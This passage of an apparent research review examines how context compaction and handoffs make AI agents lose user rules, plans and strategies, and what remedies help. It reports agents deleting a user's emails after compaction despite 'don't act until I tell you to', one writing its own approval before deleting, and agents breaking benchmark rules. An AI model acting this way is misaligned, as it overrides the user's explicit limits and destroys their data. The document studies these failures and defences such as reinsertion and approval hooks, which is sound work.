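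A fixed form seems to beat free prose when its designer can predict which facts the successor will need and the successor can't easily find them again. The checklist in the Agent Board pilot is the extreme case, since it names the answers in advance and the successor has nothing else to inspect. In the repository study, the fields were general and the successor could rerun the tests, so a missing detail often led to extra steps rather than failure. History length also matters, since in the pilot the free note was as good as the checklist for a history of 10 tables and became unreliable only as the history grew.

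The evidence for preferring a fixed form to the complete history is weaker. A successor usually does at least as well with the log as with a note when the log fits comfortably in the context and comes from a capable predecessor. The case for a short note is stronger when the log is too long, when rereading it takes a lot of compute, or when much of it consists of a weaker model's mistakes. In the last case, the files alone may work better than either the note or the log, at least in coding.

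A practical design could combine the formats. Software would fill fixed fields with exact items such as test commands, the model would explain its reasons in free prose, and a link would give access to the full log for anything else. None of these studies tested that combination. The form KC and Budathoki used has no separate field for rejected options or refused actions, so a successor would learn of them only if the model mentioned them under another heading.

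## Which instructions summaries drop

A successor can recover many facts by inspecting the environment, but not a rule such as "ask before deleting". The user may state the rule only once, and obeying it leaves no trace, because a mailbox looks the same whether the agent waited for permission or was never told to ask. The successor also has no reason to look for the rule, because it can continue the task without it.

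### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on an incident from February 2026. An email agent had reportedly begun deleting a user's messages after compaction, although she had told it to confirm first. In the experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had access to a mailbox of 460 emails. The user asked it to review the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". After that, a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion. The harness compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, before the agent had read the whole mailbox. The delete tool required no approval, so only the user's instruction protected the emails.

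The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. With the rule restated in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The summary dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept the rule.

The researchers ran the agent up to compaction only 20 times and continued each run with five different phrases, so these figures come from 20 independent summaries, 5 of which kept the rule. The difference before and after compaction may also reflect the stage of the task, because the agent spent the first part reading and by the second part was closer to the point where deleting is the obvious next step. The sessions with the restated rule give better evidence, because they started from the same summaries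 and mailboxes and differed only in the added sentence.

In the 13 remaining sessions, the agent could read the rule and still broke it. One agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. Another called the delete tool while asking for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight emails. Restoring a rule to the context therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The rest of the summary may have made the reminder less effective. In one session from the experiment, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails, which conflicts with a reminder to wait.

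### Planting rules in long histories

The same researchers built a benchmark, ConPACT, to test how widely summaries lose rules. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Never include my name in your replies or in any tool call", and added one at a time to the first user message of a long history. A compactor then shortened the history, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the result still stated the rule. The histories covered tool use, web research and ordinary chat.

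| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
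| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. Those by the open-weight models kept about 9%, while those by GPT-5.4-mini kept about half, even though its histories were more than twice as long.

The design probably exaggerates the loss. Each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first as no longer applying. Many of the rules also have nothing to do with the work around them. Wang and colleagues therefore tested 126 rules that people had written in real bug reports, using runs of coding agents that worked on those reports. In this test, none of the six compactors kept more than 28.6% of the rules, but the loss did less damage here. Given two answers to choose from, a model with only the compacted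 history chose the one that followed the rule 80 to 86% of the time, compared with 93 to 98% when the rule appeared after the summary. A model can presumably infer many of these rules from the code or from ordinary practice.

Users can make a summary somewhat more likely to keep their rules. On the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the constraints section kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Calling a rule important usually helped, and so did repeating it, although repeating it more than about 30 times added little.

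An agent can follow a rule less reliably when the history is long, even if the rule is still in it. In a further test with six of the rules, the agent could answer freely or call tools. It complied 27.8% of the time when it had never received the rule, and 73.4% when the rule was in the full history. After compaction, compliance was 31.8%, almost as low as without the rule. It rose to 99.7% when the researchers placed the rule after the summary.

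### What real coding sessions lose

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied rules that developers had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during real work. They used 44 sessions that each included at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 read each conversation up to a compaction and listed the constraints that still applied, 269 in all. It then judged whether the next summary preserved each one.

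The summaries kept about 81% of the instructions. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. That includes what to build, but not an instruction to pause for review, because the model can continue without it. A successor can't easily recover such instructions from the code, which seldom shows how the user wanted the agent to work.

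### Good scores and missing rules

The same study includes controlled experiments on three benchmarks with long tasks: replicating research papers (PaperBench), rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read (ProgramBench), and training a small language model (PostTrainBench). The researchers kept the harness the same and varied how full the context could get before compaction.

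Compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 then compacted about 15 times per run. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. None of the four alternative methods beat an ordinary summary, including one that saved the entire old context to a file the agent could reread.

The ProgramBench instructions require an original implementation and forbid copying the original program or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. Once a summary has dropped a rule, the next summary has nothing to copy it from. But part of the increase may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted most often and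 dropped the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

It is less clear that these omissions led to cheating. Among runs that had followed the rules up to the first compaction, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary omitted it and 0.3% where the summary stated it, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.33$). Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction. The coding sessions gave a similar result. When a dropped constraint became relevant again, the agent violated it in 7 of 24 cases, compared with 26 of 137 for constraints that the summary had kept ($p = 0.28$). Half of the dropped constraints never came up again. The inbox task was different because it led the agent directly towards the forbidden action.

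### Why one study finds 17% and the other 81%

ConPACT and the coding sessions give very different retention rates partly because they include different kinds of constraints. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were feature requirements, which summaries nearly always keep. ConPACT excludes these, along with anything else that belongs to the main task. But this explains only some of the gap, since summaries of the coding sessions still kept nearly two thirds of process instructions and scope exclusions.

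The two studies also differed in their histories, summaries and standards for counting a rule as kept. Rules in real sessions usually concern the work at hand, and users may state them late or repeat them. ConPACT's summaries were only several hundred tokens long for a history of 100,000. Its judge required the summary to state the rule, while the judge of the coding sessions also accepted a rule that the summary clearly implied. Both studies found that process instructions survive poorly, but neither percentage is a general rate of loss.

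Wang and colleagues knew which rule they had planted, so they could test the same history with and without it. Salle and colleagues observed rules that people actually gave, but they couldn't rerun a session to see what would have happened if the summary had kept a given rule.

Both studies rely on models as judges, the coding-session study more heavily. In ConPACT, the judge only had to look for a known sentence. It agreed with a human on all 50 summaries in one check, and with a second model on 98.5% of 1,985. In the coding sessions, a model also had to find the constraints, so the results leave out any it missed. A second model judged the same list and rated 24.5% of the constraints as dropped, compared with 19% for the first. The two agreed on 88.8% of verdicts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.68. Under both judges,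 feature requirements survived best. The ProgramBench judge has firmer support, because a human labelled 110 summaries and agreed closely with it (kappa of 0.80 to 0.96 for the three rules). Software counted the inbox deletions from calls to the delete tool, so that count needed no judge.

### Putting the rule back unchanged

One remedy for dropped rules is to store them outside the summary and have the harness reinsert them word for word after every compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this on seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, worked through some harmless steps, and then received a request that would break the rule. Agents never broke the rule when they had the full history, but they broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. When the harness reinserted the rule, which took about 47 tokens, they never broke it.

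In a check on three of the models, agents with the reinserted rule completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% for agents that had the full history, so the reminder did not simply make agents refuse more.

A test on one model, GLM-5.1, showed that leaving a rule out of the summary caused violations. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary lacked the rule, but never after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The violation rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs after its own summaries and in 53% after summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

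Rules specific to one organisation benefit most from this protection. Compaction raised violations of such rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing secrets, by only 6 points. Models often refuse to violate general norms because of their training, but they can't learn from training which region a company uses for its servers.

Reinsertion worked perfectly here but left 13 violations in the inbox experiment. Chen's agents made one decision about a clear prohibition, while the inbox agent took many steps and had to judge whether the user had given permission. The inbox reminder appeared only once, in the first message after compaction.

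The harness has to identify rules before it can store them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the harness then appended to the summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the planted rules across the three kinds of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. Asking the summariser to preserve rules was much less effective. In the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. The separate list was least reliable for rules about actions, such as asking before making a change, and caught 88% of them. A harness also needs to remove rules when they expire, such as "don't act until I tell you to" once the user approves.

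Some harnesses already have safeguards against losing instructions during compaction. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, Codex CLI reinserts its initial context after compaction, and Gemini CLI prompts the model to check whether its summary omitted anything critical. *SemaClaw* describes harness-generated reminders to restore critical constraints. Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction, but it summarises rules tied to particular files or folders along with the conversation. Anthropic therefore tells users to use the main file for any rule that must persist. None of these measures protects a rule that the user typed only in the conversation.

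The model may not follow an instruction even when it is in the main file. Anthropic describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook, a program that runs before a tool call and can block it, when an action must not happen. A hook that required the user's approval for each deletion would have prevented the deletions in all 30 inbox sessions, including the two in which the summary had kept the rule. A hook can enforce "ask before deleting" because software can recognise a call to the delete tool. An instruction to prefer primary sources is much harder to enforce this way, so it still depends on the model reading and following it.

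## Whether strategy returns with the facts

A successor may have an accurate list of its predecessor's findings and still work differently, because a strategy also includes the reasons for an approach and the options the agent gave up. Researchers have tested this less directly than they have tested facts or rules. Most of their studies use a substitute for an interrupted task, such as a chat with a returning user or a second attempt at a puzzle.

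### Stating, acting and resuming

Suppose the agent that takes over the billing program receives a note that the clock is not causing the failing test. To test whether the agent can state this fact, a researcher can ask it if the failure depends on the date. To test whether it acts on the fact, the researcher can let it work and see if it repeats the clock experiment. The researcher can also check whether the agent resumes the earlier approach of comparing the printed values with a hand calculation, or replaces it with a better one.

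An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. It may answer the question correctly and then repeat the clock experiment, or it may skip the experiment only because it never thought of running it. A successor that resumes a bad approach can do worse than one that starts over, so a test of resuming must also check whether the earlier approach was working.

The Agent Board pilot tested only what a successor could state, since the successor just answered four questions, while the inbox experiment tested how a successor acted. Studies of coding handoffs mostly count solved tasks, which doesn't show whether the strategy carried over, because a successor can solve a task by an entirely different route.

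A failure can have at least three explanations, which call for different remedies:

| Explanation | What the successor can state | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss: the information is gone | Nothing about it | Restoring the original text |
| Poor note: the record is wrong or lacks the reason | The faulty version | Correcting the note |
| Failure to use: the information is there but has no effect | The correct version | A shorter text, or a reminder at the right moment |

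### Preferences that models recall and ignore

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured the gap between stating information and acting on it. They studied assistants that remember a user's preferences, so their experiment doesn't interrupt a task. It is useful because it tests whether an assistant can state a preference and whether it acts on that same preference.

The researchers placed 1,000 preferences, 20 for each of 50 invented users, in long conversation histories. In the "Know" test, the user asked a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the "Act" test, held in a separate session, the user made a request for which the preference mattered but did not mention it, such as asking for help with a spring picnic. GPT-5 judged whether the answer took the allergy into account better than an answer from the same model without any memory. The main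 measure is the share of recalled preferences that the system also acted on:

$$\text{utilisation rate} = \frac{N_{\text{recalled and acted on}}}{N_{\text{recalled}}}$$

Even the best of 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. When a preference had to be inferred from the user's behaviour, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude recalled almost the same share, 80.9% and 80.4%, but Gemini acted on 52.2% of what it recalled and Claude on 62.3%. Across all systems, the share of recalled preferences that systems acted on was lowest for health and therapy.

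Lost preferences can't explain these failures, because the rate counts only preferences the system had just recalled. But the form of the stored text matters. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of recalled preferences with the whole history in its context, and on 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations.

The Act test is noisier than the Know test. When users revealed preferences only in passing, GPT-4o-mini recalled 9.1% of them but passed 14.4% of the Act tests. Some of its answers may have suited the preference by luck. The gap between Know and Act scores may be smaller after a context reset, since a handoff note is usually short and the successor knows it concerns the current task. But the results are a good reason not to judge a handoff by quizzing the successor on the note's contents.

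### Looking for a plan inside the model

A plan might still influence an agent after its text is gone from the context. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this influence in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads its context. They used ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks.

Before an agent's second action, the researchers asked it for a step-by-step plan, and then let it finish the task with the plan in its history. Afterwards they replayed the same run, with the same actions and observations, but left out the request for a plan and the agent's reply. At each step they compared the model's hidden states in the two versions:

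$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{with plan}},\ \mathbf{h}_{\text{without plan}})$$

The contrast is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Mehta and Datta call this method replay pairing.

On 80 tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the contrast was almost zero before the plan, 0.453 at the first action after it, and 0.110 at the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop, from 0.382 to 0.068. With Qwen3, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, the contrast instead grew to about 0.13 by the last steps measured.

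The first version of the paper, *Plans Don't Persist* (2026), presented the drop as evidence that ordinary agents do not carry plans forward but depend on the plan's text staying in the context. The revised version makes a narrower claim, because the model in the replay was never given the plan and so could not have forgotten it. After the first action, both histories also contain the thought the agent wrote while following the plan. That thought may repeat part of the plan, so a small contrast can mean that part of the plan is in both histories. The revision also discards a 12.4-fold drop on question-answering tasks, because the software had copied the plan into the history that was supposed to lack it.

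A model keeps nothing between calls, so once every trace of a plan has left the text, the plan can't survive in the model's hidden states. It can still survive indirectly, in the actions the agent took while following it and in their effects on the environment.

### Keeping the plan and losing everything else

The sharp fall in ALFWorld success after agents lost their earlier history comes from the same paper. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B on 30 tasks, five times each. One condition kept the full history. The other three cut it to the system instructions and the four most recent messages, and two of those added information about the plan.

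| What the agent could read | Successful runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Full history | 85 (56.7%) |
| Instructions and last four messages | 33 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the plan | 31 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus reminders | 37 (24.7%) |

A probe decided when to send the reminders. It was a simple formula that estimated from the model's hidden states how much difference the plan would make at that step. In the replay experiment, such a formula explained 85% of the variation in the contrast on new tasks, compared with 58% for one that used only the number of steps taken. The probe triggered an average of 6.1 reminders per shortened run, with little effect on success.

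The first version attributed the fall of 34.7 percentage points to the removal of plans. But the shortened histories had also lost most of the agent's actions and observations, and keeping the plan did not help. Because the plan was written before the agent's second action, reinserting it restored the agent's original intentions but not its later findings or its progress.

The most plausible explanation is therefore that the agents lost information, mainly information other than the plan. The figures have no margins of error because the researchers kept only the totals. The conditions also allowed contexts of different lengths. In a separate test on 30 tasks, repeatedly reinserting the plan changed the number solved by at most one.

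### Retrying a lost puzzle

A puzzle that can become unsolvable shows more clearly whether an agent changes its approach. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents play puzzle games by clicking and dragging on a screen. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, the player frees boards by moving the screws that hold them in place to empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole. Once no hole is free, the level is lost, but the game doesn't indicate this and only rejects every further move.

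The researchers took 24 failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and restarted the level three times after each, which gave 72 retries from matching boards. They cleared the history of the failed attempt in one retry, kept it in another, and replaced it in the third with the agent's own summary of the failure. They repeated the comparison with three models, for another 54 retries.

None of the 126 retries completed the level. With 42 retries in each condition, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, even if the retries were independent. The result rules out a large benefit from either kind of memory, but it doesn't show how the three conditions rank.

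In 79% of the retries, the agent ended in exactly the same dead end as before, and agents with the full history did so at least as often as agents without it. The retries were not copies of one another, since the first move differed between memory conditions in 20 of the 24 cases. Some of this variation may be unrelated to memory, because an agent can choose differently when it runs twice from the same board.

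The summaries help explain the result. All 24 listed faulty clicks or missing observations as the cause of the failure. None mentioned that the holes had run out or included a different plan, and 15 included instructions for the next attempt to continue the failed one. An agent that followed those instructions resumed its predecessor's strategy when it should have changed it.

These notes were poor, but a better summariser might not have been enough, because agents with the complete history failed too. The history included a series of rejected moves on a board with no free holes, but the agent had misread this evidence and never drew the correct lesson, so there was no good strategy for the reset to erase.

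Two other experiments from the study separate facts from strategy. In the first, Zhang and colleagues placed Sol on 24 lost boards. Without help, it restarted the level or otherwise recovered in 8 runs. When told truthfully that the board needed recovery, it recovered in 23. A hint that also named the restart control worked no better. Both hints changed what Sol did next but did not improve its plan for the level. In 34 of the 45 runs that recovered after either hint, it went on to build a new dead end.

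In the second experiment, Sol played with or without a card explaining the rules of each game. The card raised the share of rules Sol could state from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 16 sessions, Sol could state every rule by the end, yet it left levels unsolved in 7 of those sessions. The rules describe single moves, and a player also has to work out what will still be possible after a series of moves.

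The researchers did not test whether the agent could use a correct explanation of why an attempt had failed, such as a note that the opening used up the holes without freeing a board. Repeated failure may eventually change an agent's approach. On one hard level, GPT-6 Astra, which could also run code, hit the same dead end five times and solved the level on its eighth attempt. A human player changed the opening after one failure and solved the level on the third attempt.

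### Storing lessons or storing records

The puzzle summaries were misleading because the agents had misinterpreted their failures. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents do better with records of what happened or with lessons drawn from those records. Its agents carried memory from one task to similar tasks, so the study examines reuse rather than interrupted work.

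The tasks came from household, shopping and science simulations, with three models tested on each. In one condition, an agent could look up complete records of past attempts and their outcomes. In another, it could look up rules, summaries and skills that a model had inferred from such records. In a third, it could look up both. The researchers' own method stores only the records. For each new task, it either shows the agent relevant records directly or has a model turn them into guidance. The guidance may describe successful actions, set out a strategy or list mistakes to avoid. The system discards it after the task.

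| What the system stored | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Inferred lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and inferred lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Stored lessons were better than no memory in all nine combinations of model and simulation, despite what the paper's title suggests. They were usually worse than the records they came from, and adding them to the records lowered average performance. The problem was storing strategy rather than using it, since the best method often relied on guidance written for the task at hand.

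A more direct comparison used the same temporary guidance and changed only whether the system kept it for later tasks. Discarding the guidance was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. A lesson that suited one task may have misled the agent on the next. Wang and colleagues also suggest that mistakes can continue after the lesson that caused them is gone. An agent follows a wrong rule, its actions enter the records, and a model later infers the same rule from those records. They found an association consistent with this but could not establish that one wrong lesson caused another.

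The accuracy of a lesson clearly matters. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without supplied skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with versions that contained a wrong rule. Compared with having no skills, the agent completed about five more tasks with the correct versions and about one fewer with the wrong ones. Checking lessons before storing them only partly helped. On the shopping tasks, filtering lessons with GPT-5.5 raised success with stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the filtered lessons to the temporary-guidance method lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

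These results are a reason to keep the log at a handoff, so that the successor can form its own interpretation. A strategy note is probably less dangerous in a handoff than these results suggest, because the successor continues the same task and its predecessor's conclusions are more likely to apply. In the coding handoffs, summaries that successors wrote from the log were not consistently better than those their predecessors wrote. Xie's agents also benefited from inherited lessons about the graphics-card task, which came from earlier runs of the same task.

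### Carrying a diagnosis across a rollback

A rollback makes only some of an agent's knowledge false. If the agent took a key from a drawer before the rollback, it no longer has the key but still knows which drawer to open. Yu, Yao and colleagues designed a memory around this distinction in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026).

A model reviews the run at intervals, or when the agent requests it, and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it diagnoses the failure, and another step picks the latest checkpoint without that problem. The system then restores the environment and the agent's history from that checkpoint. It keeps a separate record of the goal, reusable knowledge of the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and an account of the latest failure. This record excludes the agent's current situation, which must come from the restored checkpoint. The system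 treats observations that depended on undone actions as history that the agent must check again.

Across three benchmarks, the method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best results their method can achieve are at least as good as those of more restricted methods, because it can make every choice those methods can. The proof doesn't show that the reviewing model chooses well.

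They warn that an agent that keeps too little may repeat a failure, while one that overgeneralises from a single failure may rule out an approach that would have worked. The method limits the second risk by recording each failure with the conditions at the time, and by treating a pattern as general knowledge only when several attempts support it.

A wrong diagnosis could still do more damage here than in an ordinary note, because the system uses the same diagnosis to choose the checkpoint and to guide the next attempt. Repetition is also weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. All 24 puzzle summaries attributed the failures to faulty clicks or missing observations, and all 24 were wrong. A memory system that counted such agreement as evidence could store a shared mistake as a lasting rule.

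### Clearing a misleading history

Losing the history can also help a search agent change its approach, as seems to have happened in the stalled *CompAct-Bench* run. In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent to decide when to clear its context and what to carry forward.

The agent lists the criteria that a correct answer must meet, then starts searching. After each tool call, it sees how much context and how many turns it has left. When the search stalls or the history becomes too cluttered, it can call a tool named Seal Memory. It then writes a structured note of its evidence and failed hypotheses, and the harness clears everything except the question and the note. A second tool retrieves details from the stored memory. When the agent has an answer, it checks it against the criteria. If the check fails, the search resumes with a list of the rejected answers, the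 unmet criteria and advice on where to look next.

The record of failures in *Traverse* is close to a handoff note with a field for rejected options, where the reasons for rejection come from an explicit check. A search agent can often identify exactly why a candidate fails, as with the article that had one author too many. The puzzle agents had no such criterion and guessed at the cause of their failures. This difference may explain why a record of failures seems more useful in *Traverse*, although no experiment has compared the two settings.

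The system scored 72.83 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, which was higher than other open systems of similar size. The score reflects the training, the criteria and the checking as well as the notes. On this benchmark, the harness could also discard the whole context if the agent ran out of space. Ma and colleagues report that clearing the context when the agent chose to worked better than compacting it automatically. This result suggests that timing and content matter, but it doesn't show how often an agent took a new approach after a reset, or whether that was why it succeeded.

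The training method also suggests that learning to write such notes is difficult. The researchers first had the model imitate a stronger one, leaving out examples in which the stronger model cleared its context too early or after finding the answer. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. When they rewarded every segment of a successful run, training became unstable and the model did not reliably learn when to clear its context. A run may succeed only because its last reset removed misleading evidence, so rewarding the earlier segments can reinforce the mistakes that made the reset necessary.

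The researchers solved this by training only on the segment after the last reset. The agent writes each note at the end of an earlier segment, so this stage directly rewards it for using notes well but not for writing them.

### Reminders during a run

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for an agent's failure to use information it already has. The agent violates a requirement it identified earlier, or retries a command that has already failed, even though the information may still be in the context.

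Their remedy is a second model that watches the agent's recent steps and maintains a separate memory. The memory contains facts and requirements, a record of what the agent has tried and what happened, and notes on progress that the agent never sees. At regular intervals, the second model updates the memory and then either adds a short reminder to the agent's next prompt or does nothing. Its instructions discourage giving broad strategic advice or repeating anything the agent can already see.

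When Claude Opus 4.6 managed the memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, the gains were only 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench, or about two of its 89 tasks, and 2.5 points on τ²-Bench. Part of Sonnet's gain may therefore have come from the stronger model's judgement.

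Wu and colleagues also report that selective reminders worked better than showing the agent the whole memory or sending a reminder every time. If lost information were the only problem, showing the whole memory should have worked about as well. This suggests that part of the problem was the agent failing to use information it had. Some of the gain may still have come from restoring lost information, because some of it had left the working agent's context.

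The reminders in *Plans Fade Fast* had almost no effect, perhaps because they repeated a plan from the start of the task to an agent that had lost most of its history. Wu and colleagues' reminders came from an up-to-date record that included failed attempts, and were added to the agent's ordinary context. Because this record is separate from the working agent, it could in principle survive a context reset and be used to remind the successor just before it repeats a rejected step. Wu and colleagues tested reminders within a run, so their results don't show whether an agent with a fresh context would respond the same way.

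## An experiment that kills and restarts agents mid-task

Handoff notes and reminders are meant to prevent a successor's mistakes. Another approach is to let a restarted agent make mistakes and have the environment reject them. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested this in a simulated mining settlement. In separate experiments, they killed agents mid-task, replaced agents with a language model that kept no memory, and gave agents false information. Each time, they checked whether the settlement's official record stayed correct.

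### A settlement with one official record

The settlement, Copperhollow, has five agents with standing duties such as drawing water, mining ore and hauling it. Agents can't change anything directly, so they submit each act to a ledger, a log that only grows, and the software checks the act against the actual state of the settlement. If the act is possible, the ledger accepts it and the settlement changes. Otherwise the ledger rejects it and returns a reason in a fixed format, such as `already_at_destination` for a load of ore that is already in place. The agent's identity and beliefs don't affect the decision.

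An act takes effect only when the ledger accepts it, so an agent that stops halfway can't leave the record different from what actually happened, as it could with the invoice payment. The ledger also holds the agents' duties and any temporary reservations of shared resources. When an agent finishes a piece of work, the entry identifies the material it used, so the researchers could count exactly how often the ledger accepted the same work twice.

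Marsden and colleagues ran two kinds of agent. One is a deterministic program, which always behaves the same way from the same starting conditions. It stores beliefs, which are statements it uses to choose its actions, and labels each with a source and a weight. But it ignores these labels when it chooses actions and uses only the content of the beliefs. It also doesn't use refusals in any of its decisions.

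The other kind is a panel of five agents that all call DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight language model with 284 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2026). The model's context contains the duties and events that the ledger discloses, and the panel saves nothing of its own. Stopping its process therefore erases all its information about the task.

The researchers fixed the conditions and the scoring in advance and ran each condition three times. A run covered one simulated week.

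### Restarting the programs

In the restart test, the researchers killed the programs partway through a job, at minute 65,604 on the simulation's clock. Ten game-minutes later, they reconnected the programs as fresh sessions, which received their duties again from the ledger. In all three runs, the first accepted act came at minute 65,624, ten game-minutes after the programs reconnected. The ledger accepted no duplicate work.

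The programs resumed quickly compared with their pace in quiet weeks, when the ledger accepted only 16 to 18 acts a week from all five together, or about one every ten hours. But the paper gives no estimate of when the same act would have happened without a kill, so we can't tell how long the restart delayed it.

The low number of acts also makes the absence of duplicates less impressive, since there was little finished work to repeat. A more basic problem is that the score counts only what the ledger accepted. A restarted program could have tried to repeat finished work many times and still scored zero duplicates if the ledger rejected every attempt. Marsden and colleagues don't report how many such attempts the programs made.

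### Restarting the panel

Restarting the panel was a harder test because, unlike the programs, the panel had no mechanism of its own for rebuilding beliefs. After the restart, it had only the information the ledger disclosed. The ledger again accepted no duplicate work in any of the three runs. The panel was also much more active than the programs, with 321 to 429 accepted acts in a quiet week. If it was similarly active in the restart runs, it had many more chances to repeat work.

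The researchers also graded the restarted panel's statements about the settlement against the ledger. The model could list up to 12 statements at each call. After the kill, 99.9%, 91.8% and 98.6% of the graded statements were correct in the three runs. The averages for the panel's four test conditions ranged from 96.0% to 97.5%, so the restart did no obvious damage, although one run was noticeably worse. The paper doesn't report how long the panel took to make its first accepted act, so its speed of recovery can't be compared with that of the programs.

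The ledger itself seems to be enough for recovery, because in the panel's restart an agent with no machinery for rebuilding its knowledge also picked up its duties. Marsden and colleagues had first credited the recovery partly to that machinery. The result resembles the coding runs in *CompAct-Bench* in which a successor finished from the saved repository without any history. Unlike a repository, the ledger stores open commitments as well as finished work.

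For both restarts, the researchers checked duties, duplicates and statements of fact. They did not check strategy, meaning whether an agent returned to the approach it had been following or avoided one it had given up. Hauling ore may need little strategy, since an agent mostly needs to know its duty and where the ore is.

### One false belief and 828 refused hauls

Refusals were rare when nothing disturbed the settlement, and there were none in 21 undisturbed runs with the programs. They became common when an agent had a false belief or wanted something that another agent had reserved.

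| Cause of the refusals | Agent | Refused attempts in each run |
|---|---|---|
| False belief formed during "sleep" | Programs | 813, 835, 836 |
| False message from a trusted source | Programs | 961, 837, 877 |
| False message, with no trust check | Programs | 884, 992, 897 |
| False message from a distrusted source | Programs | 0, 0, 0 |
| Reserved resource | Programs | 42, 41, 39 |
| Reserved resource | Panel | 1, 1, 3 |

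The first row concerns a nightly routine that turns recent experience into lasting beliefs. According to Taniwha AI's *Technical Overview* (2026), a document from the researchers' company, the programs' design can also produce speculative hypotheses from incomplete evidence. The routine generated 19, 17 and 17 hypotheses in the three runs. In each run, a program acted on exactly one of them, the false belief that a load of ore was still lying loose for it to haul, when the load had already reached its destination. The program kept trying to haul it all week, and the ledger rejected an average of 828 attempts per run. When the researchers turned the routine off, the programs formed no such beliefs and the problem disappeared.

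Every one of these attempts was to redo finished work. The refusal included the fact that the load was already at its destination, which would have corrected the belief, but the program did not use this information. Marsden and colleagues had predicted that the programs would treat speculation more cautiously than knowledge, but they report that labeling the belief as speculation had no effect.

A handoff note can fail in the same way. Marking a claim as doubtful helps only if the mark changes what the next agent does. A language-model agent can at least read the word "unconfirmed" and respond to it, but nothing guarantees that it will.

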